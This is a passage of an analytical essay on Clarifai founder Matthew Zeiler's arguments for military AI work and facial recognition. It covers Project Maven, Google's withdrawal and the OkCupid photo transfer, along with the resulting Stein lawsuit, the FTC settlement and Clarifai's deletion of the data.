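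It is less clear that China was ahead. Manson told Bateman in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that the fear of Chinese AI was "invented a little bit" to encourage American work on AI. She reasoned that US military documents began discussing AI warfare before China's did. She didn't doubt that China could develop the technology quickly, so her argument weakens Zeiler's use of "already" more than the worry about Chinese AI.

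A race also works against accuracy, because the more seriously a government takes the China argument, the less likely it is to wait for the proof of reliability that Arkin wanted. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven, pushed to put minimally tested software into real wars, and argued that this was the only way to improve it and teach soldiers to trust it. He may have been right about how software improves, but in the meantime people on the ground are harmed by its errors.

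O'Sullivan proposed a treaty in response. She pointed out that other countries would get autonomous weapons too, and that international norms already condemn chemical and biological weapons. The precedent is encouraging but imperfect. Countries have worked on the issue at the United Nations for more than a decade without agreeing even on a definition of autonomy. Inspectors would also struggle to verify a ban, because the difference between a drone that needs human permission to attack and one that doesn't may be a few lines of code. China's work is a good reason for the US to study these weapons and prepare defenses against them, but it doesn't show that using them would be safe.

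### Missiles, bridges and America's security

Zeiler's claim that Clarifai supplies general technology and builds no missiles is partly persuasive. People don't generally blame a camera company for every use of its cameras, and Clarifai's 2018 post pointed out that the Maven work could also help with disaster response and search and rescue. The Pentagon said at the time of Metz's article that it had not used AI from Google or Clarifai for offensive purposes.

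But a supplier's responsibility depends on what it knows and what it does for the customer. Zeiler expected the technology to reach autonomous weapons and told his staff so, and the Pentagon later paid Clarifai to develop new capabilities for classified systems. Clarifai therefore can't claim to be as innocent as a shop that sells cameras to strangers. Zeiler may have known less in 2018, when officials said publicly that Maven had nothing to do with targeting. Manson found, however, that Cukor and his backers had intended it for targeting from the start.

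Zeiler also reminded NPR that attacks don't always target people. A strike might hit an unattended weapons cache, or a bridge to slow an enemy down. These are among the easiest strikes to justify, and some autonomous weapons are less alarming than others for the same reason. O'Sullivan admitted that many people aren't especially frightened by the Harop, an Israeli drone that finds enemy radar signals and dives into their source.

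But Maven's early work was finding cars and people. A car usually has someone in it, and a detector that recognizes a bridge doesn't show whether a family is crossing it. The target's surroundings matter too. Manson said that the military expects to tolerate more error at sea, where a miss may hit only water, than in a city. Zeiler's examples could justify an autonomous weapon that attacks only radars or warships in an area clear of civilians, but they don't justify the broader claim he made to Metz.

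Finally, Zeiler argued that Clarifai should serve "society's best interests, and that includes America's security." Many people who dislike Maven would agree. The US used Maven to help Ukraine defend itself against Russia, passing on 267 possible targets on one record day, according to Kraus. Brad Smith, then Microsoft's president, made a related point at a New York Times conference in 2019, saying that technology companies must stand by the people who risk their lives for the country.

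This is a good reason to work with the military, but it doesn't settle which work a company should accept. Society also has an interest in knowing what its military does, but Maven's budget is secret and its records have been exempt from public information requests for years.

### What did Google's withdrawal change?

Unlike Clarifai, Google gave up Maven in 2018, after its staff petitioned against taking part in "the business of war". It also published AI principles, promising not to use AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. Asaro, who had organized a letter from academics against Maven, warned that how Google enacted the principles would matter more than the statement, according to Stanford CIS's *Google Renounces AI Weapons; Will Still Work With Military*.

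His warning was a good one. Google's algorithms continued to support operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. Maven then kept using them, with another company maintaining them, until Apple bought that company in early 2020. Microsoft and Amazon took on more of the work, and Cukor persuaded Palantir to build the display he had wanted from Google. In 2025 Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance.

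By 2026 Anthropic had taken a third position, doing classified military work but refusing to let its models be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, while Google was more willing to accept the military's terms. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter asking their companies to keep limits on both uses, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Their request was much narrower than that of Google's staff in 2018, who had wanted no part in war.

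The withdrawal had some effect. Maven lost the partner Cukor wanted most, and Palantir's pilot took another six months. Metz reported that the Pentagon began writing its own ethical principles partly because it needed the industry's support. But Maven continued, with as many as 20 other companies still working on it.

Sean Alger, who ran Clarifai's government business, had expected this and said that Google's exit would improve his chances. His remark illustrates the best argument against a boycott by one company, which is that a rival can take the contract. The same argument weakens Zeiler's case, because if another company would have supplied much the same software, Clarifai's participation saved few lives that would otherwise have been lost. In that case, Zeiler can't claim much credit for the benefits while treating the harms as inevitable.

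## How did Zeiler defend facial recognition and the use of OkCupid photos?

Zeiler defended facial recognition, software that identifies people from images of their faces, much as he defended military AI. He pointed to the good it could do and asked the public to trust the companies that build it. In July 2019 he told Cade Metz that Clarifai would sell facial recognition to foreign governments, militaries and police departments if the circumstances were right, and that banning sales to entire countries made no sense. He said in The New York Times' *Facial Recognition Tech Is Growing Stronger, Thanks to Your Face* (2019) that there had to be "some level of trust with tech companies like Clarifai".

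Judging buyers individually has advantages over banning sales to a whole country. A ban would block a country's hospitals along with its secret police, and it would still allow sales to an abusive police force in a permitted country. But judging buyers individually requires someone to do it and a standard to apply. Metz had reported four months earlier that Clarifai's promised ethics post never materialized, and his July article gives no example of a sale that Zeiler would refuse.

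A year earlier, Zeiler had told Bloomberg that he expected controversies like the one over Maven to fade as people saw how useful the technology was. As an example, he asked, "What happens when someone steals your kid when you're at the grocery store?" He then asked whether a parent would want the best technology, or tools from the 1970s and 80s and a lot of manual work, and said, "It's a tradeoff."

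Almost any parent would want the best technology. But to find one child through a city's cameras, software has to scan the face of everyone who walks past them. Police could run that search once, under a court order, and delete everyone else's data, or they could leave the system running. Zeiler's example is a good argument for the single search but a much weaker one for the permanent system, and a company that sells to police has limited control over which they choose.

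### Estimating age and identifying a person

Clarifai sold software for two tasks that people often confuse. Facial recognition identifies a person, or at least determines whether two photos show the same person. Face analysis estimates traits such as age, sex and race without identifying the person. Both can start from the same kind of convolutional network, which turns a photo into a list of numbers, but they need different training.

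For face analysis, each training photo needs a label, such as the person's age group. A final layer turns the list of numbers into a probability for each group $a$:

$$p(a\mid x)=\frac{e^{\,w_a\cdot z(x)}}{\sum_b e^{\,w_b\cdot z(x)}}$$

where $w_a$ is a set of learned weights for that group and the sum runs over all the groups. The first guesses are close to random. Training compares each guess with the label and adjusts the weights to make the correct group more probable, and over many photos the network picks up on wrinkles, hairlines and whatever else tends to go with age. Sex and race work the same way with other labels. The result might be "woman, 30 to 39", which fits millions of people.

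For facial recognition, the training set needs several photos of each person. A common method adjusts the network until two photos of the same person produce similar lists and photos of different people produce different ones. The list then serves as a face template, and the software declares a match if

$$\lVert z(x_1)-z(x_2)\rVert < t$$

that is, if the distance between two templates is below a threshold $t$. Training requires no names. A name comes in later, when the user compares a template with photos of known people, such as a file of driver's licenses. A higher threshold catches more true matches but also flags more strangers. Police looking for a kidnapped child might accept ten false alarms, since an officer can quickly see that a child is the wrong one, but ten false alarms would be far less acceptable if each led to an arrest.

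A dating site is a good source for both kinds of training because its users post several photos of themselves and fill in details that can serve as labels. Zeiler told The New York Times that Clarifai had used OkCupid's photos to build a service that could identify the age, sex and race of faces, which is face analysis. News reports generally say that the photos trained facial recognition. The photos may also have been used for that, but Zeiler's description doesn't establish it. Neither use has much to do with his missing-child example, because people on dating sites are adults and estimating a child's age doesn't reveal which child it is.

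Face analysis can do harm without identifying anyone by name. A government can use software that guesses ethnicity to watch an ethnic minority, and the Times article mentions a Chinese company, Megvii, that has provided technology for monitoring Uighurs. There is no evidence that Clarifai's software was used this way, but the possibility matters because Zeiler was proposing to sell to foreign governments without ruling out any country.

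To find faces, Clarifai also began working on a tool to collect images from Insecam, a website that taps into surveillance cameras in city centers and private spaces without authorization. Zeiler said Clarifai dropped the project in 2018 after some employees protested, before it had gathered any images.

### The OkCupid photos

In a September 2014 email, Zeiler told Maxwell Krohn, one of OkCupid's founders, that Clarifai was collecting data and had just realized that "OKCupid must have a HUGE amount of awesome data for this." Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* quotes the email from court documents.

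The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceptive business practices, gives the fullest account of what followed in its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief*. According to the complaint, OkCupid gave Clarifai access to nearly three million user photos, along with each user's demographic and location information. OkCupid's president and its chief technology officer were directly involved. Clarifai paid nothing and provided no services in return, and OkCupid did not restrict how Clarifai could use the data.

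According to the FTC, OkCupid gave Clarifai access to the photos because all of OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai. Zeiler had similarly told the Times in 2019 that Clarifai had access because some of the founders had invested.

OkCupid's privacy policy allowed it to share personal information with service providers, business partners and companies in the same corporate family, or when the law required it. Before sharing with anyone else, OkCupid promised to tell users and let them opt out. The FTC alleged that Clarifai fit none of the permitted categories and that OkCupid never told its users.

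In 2019 an OkCupid spokeswoman told the Times that Clarifai had contacted the company in 2014 about collaborating on "unbiased A.I. and facial recognition technology". She said that OkCupid "did not enter into any commercial agreement" and had no current relationship with Clarifai. She did not address whether Clarifai had obtained the photos without OkCupid's consent.

All of this may have been literally true, since the FTC also found no agreement and no payment. But the missing agreement is part of what made the transfer improper, because the privacy policy might have allowed sharing with a real business partner. OkCupid went further with users who asked about Clarifai, telling them that "any implication that OkCupid released users' information" to Clarifai was false. If the FTC's account is right, this denial was untrue.

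The stated aim of unbiased software was reasonable, since more varied training photos can reduce the extra errors on darker skin that O'Sullivan had criticized. But OkCupid could have asked its users whether they wanted to contribute their photos.

### Stein v. Clarifai

Jordan Stein, an OkCupid user in Illinois, had uploaded about five photos of herself. She learned from the Times article that Clarifai had obtained users' pictures, and in 2020 she sued Clarifai under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which restricts how companies collect and keep face scans. She alleged that Clarifai had used her facial information for profit without her consent.

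No court ruled on whether Stein was right. Judge Sara Ellis of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois dismissed the case on March 16, 2021, because Clarifai, a New York company, had not directed the relevant conduct at Illinois. She found in her *Opinion and Order* that Krohn had provided the photos from his personal email account and that nothing tied this to the state. Clarifai had sold its demographic model to two Illinois customers, who used it at most 58 times, earning the company about seven cents at $1.20 per thousand operations. The dismissal was without prejudice, so Stein could sue again in a court that had jurisdiction.

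Clarifai told the court that it did not know where the OkCupid users lived, and Ellis accepted this because Stein had not rebutted it. Five years later, the FTC alleged that OkCupid had given Clarifai location information for each user. Stein could have used the FTC's evidence to challenge Clarifai's statement, though the statement and the allegation could both be true if Clarifai had discarded the information or never looked at it. The ruling might still have been the same, since knowing that some users live in Illinois is not the same as targeting the state.

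Other plaintiffs have lost similar cases. Illinois residents sued several larger companies over a set of face photos that IBM had compiled, and courts dismissed the cases against Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies*.

### The FTC case and the deletion

The FTC began investigating after the Times article and demanded documents from Match Group, OkCupid's parent company, in March 2020. Two years later it asked a federal court to enforce the demand, saying that Match was withholding "nearly every responsive internal communication" through overbroad claims of legal privilege, according to The National Law Review (2022). Match replied that the FTC had improper motives. Law360's *Match Group’s Discovery, Seal Motions Denied In FTC Enforcement Action* (2023) reports that a magistrate judge found Match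 had not shown this and refused to seal the proceedings. The FTC eventually won the dispute over the documents.

On March 30, 2026, the FTC filed a complaint against OkCupid's operating company and Match Group Americas, an affiliate that provides its services, along with a settlement. The FTC alleged that OkCupid had broken a promise to its users. It did not accuse Clarifai, which had made no promise to those users, or Zeiler of wrongdoing. The FTC also alleged that OkCupid and Match had spent years concealing the transfer, including by trying to obstruct its investigation.

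The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) would bar the two companies from misrepresenting how they collect, use, share, protect or delete personal information, or what their privacy controls do. It would last 20 years, with record-keeping and some reporting duties for the first ten. The companies neither admitted nor denied the allegations and paid no fine. The order takes legal force only when a judge signs it, and the FTC still listed the case as pending in April.

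These terms were mild even by the FTC's standards. The law firm Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* points out that many earlier privacy orders required companies to run a privacy program or notify the people affected, and this one required neither. The lack of a fine is easier to defend because, according to Reuters, the FTC has no authority to impose one for the violations it alleged.

The order also did not cover Clarifai's copies of the data. Douglas Farrar, a former FTC director of public affairs, complained that Clarifai still had the images and that the agency had not ordered it to delete "the models trained on stolen data", according to The New Republic's *Trump’s FTC Settles With Match Over Nightmare Dating App Case* (2026). "Stolen" is too strong, since OkCupid's own executives handed the photos over. The FTC would probably also have had to bring a case against Clarifai to order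 it to delete anything. But Farrar had identified the main gap in the settlement, which regulated what OkCupid may say in future but did not address the photos already in use.

The FTC's settlement order left out deletion, but within weeks, on April 7, Clarifai certified to the agency that it had deleted the data. On April 16 it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, that it had also deleted any models trained on the data and had never shared the data with third parties. Trahan called this "a step in the right direction" but said the FTC should never have settled for less. Joe Simonson, an FTC spokesman, replied that the issue was "completely baseless" and that Democrats had manufactured it, but he didn't explain why the order had left out deletion.

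Deleting the models matters as much as deleting the photos, because a trained network keeps what it learned after the photos are gone. It is also harder to do completely. If any customers built models on a network trained on OkCupid faces, those models may still retain some of that training. Clarifai did not tell Reuters how many models it had deleted or how long they had been in use, and The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) notes that nobody outside the company knows whether derived models survive.

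### Did Clarifai earn the trust Zeiler asked for?

Zeiler was candid about the photos when OkCupid was not. He told a reporter where they came from and why Clarifai could get them. Almost seven years later, the FTC's account matched his on both points. If he had declined to comment, there might have been no investigation.

Clarifai also seems to have handled its photos better than some universities handled theirs. There is no public evidence that it shared the OkCupid data or used it to track anyone, and it deleted the data without being ordered to, although the FTC may have asked privately. Researchers at Stanford, by contrast, filmed customers in a San Francisco café and shared a database of more than 10,000 images, which academics linked to Megvii and to China's National University of Defense Technology later used.

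But Zeiler wanted people to trust a company that had not asked them for their pictures. He requested the OkCupid data himself, through an investor, and accepted it without a contract. OkCupid's users learned of this from a newspaper almost five years later. In the same 2019 interview, he said that a large social network had agreed to let Clarifai train facial recognition on its images, and that the network's terms of service allowed it. He declined to name the network, so its users couldn't know that their images were being used this way. The terms-of-service argument also doesn't apply to OkCupid, whose policy prohibited the transfer, according to the FTC.

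The Insecam project counts both for and against Clarifai. The company stopped building the tool because its employees objected, which many companies would not have done. But work had already begun, and the employees could object only because they knew about the project. Staff on Project Maven complained that they learned too late what they were building, and people outside the company knew even less.

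It is reasonable to trust a company when somebody can check what it does. In this case the useful checks came from employees, a reporter and a federal agency, and the agency's took more than six years. By 2019, O'Sullivan, who had overseen one of Clarifai's face databases before she resigned, was helping to build a tool that would let people find out whether their pictures were in a face database. The tool covered only openly shared databases, so an OkCupid user could not have used it to check Clarifai's.
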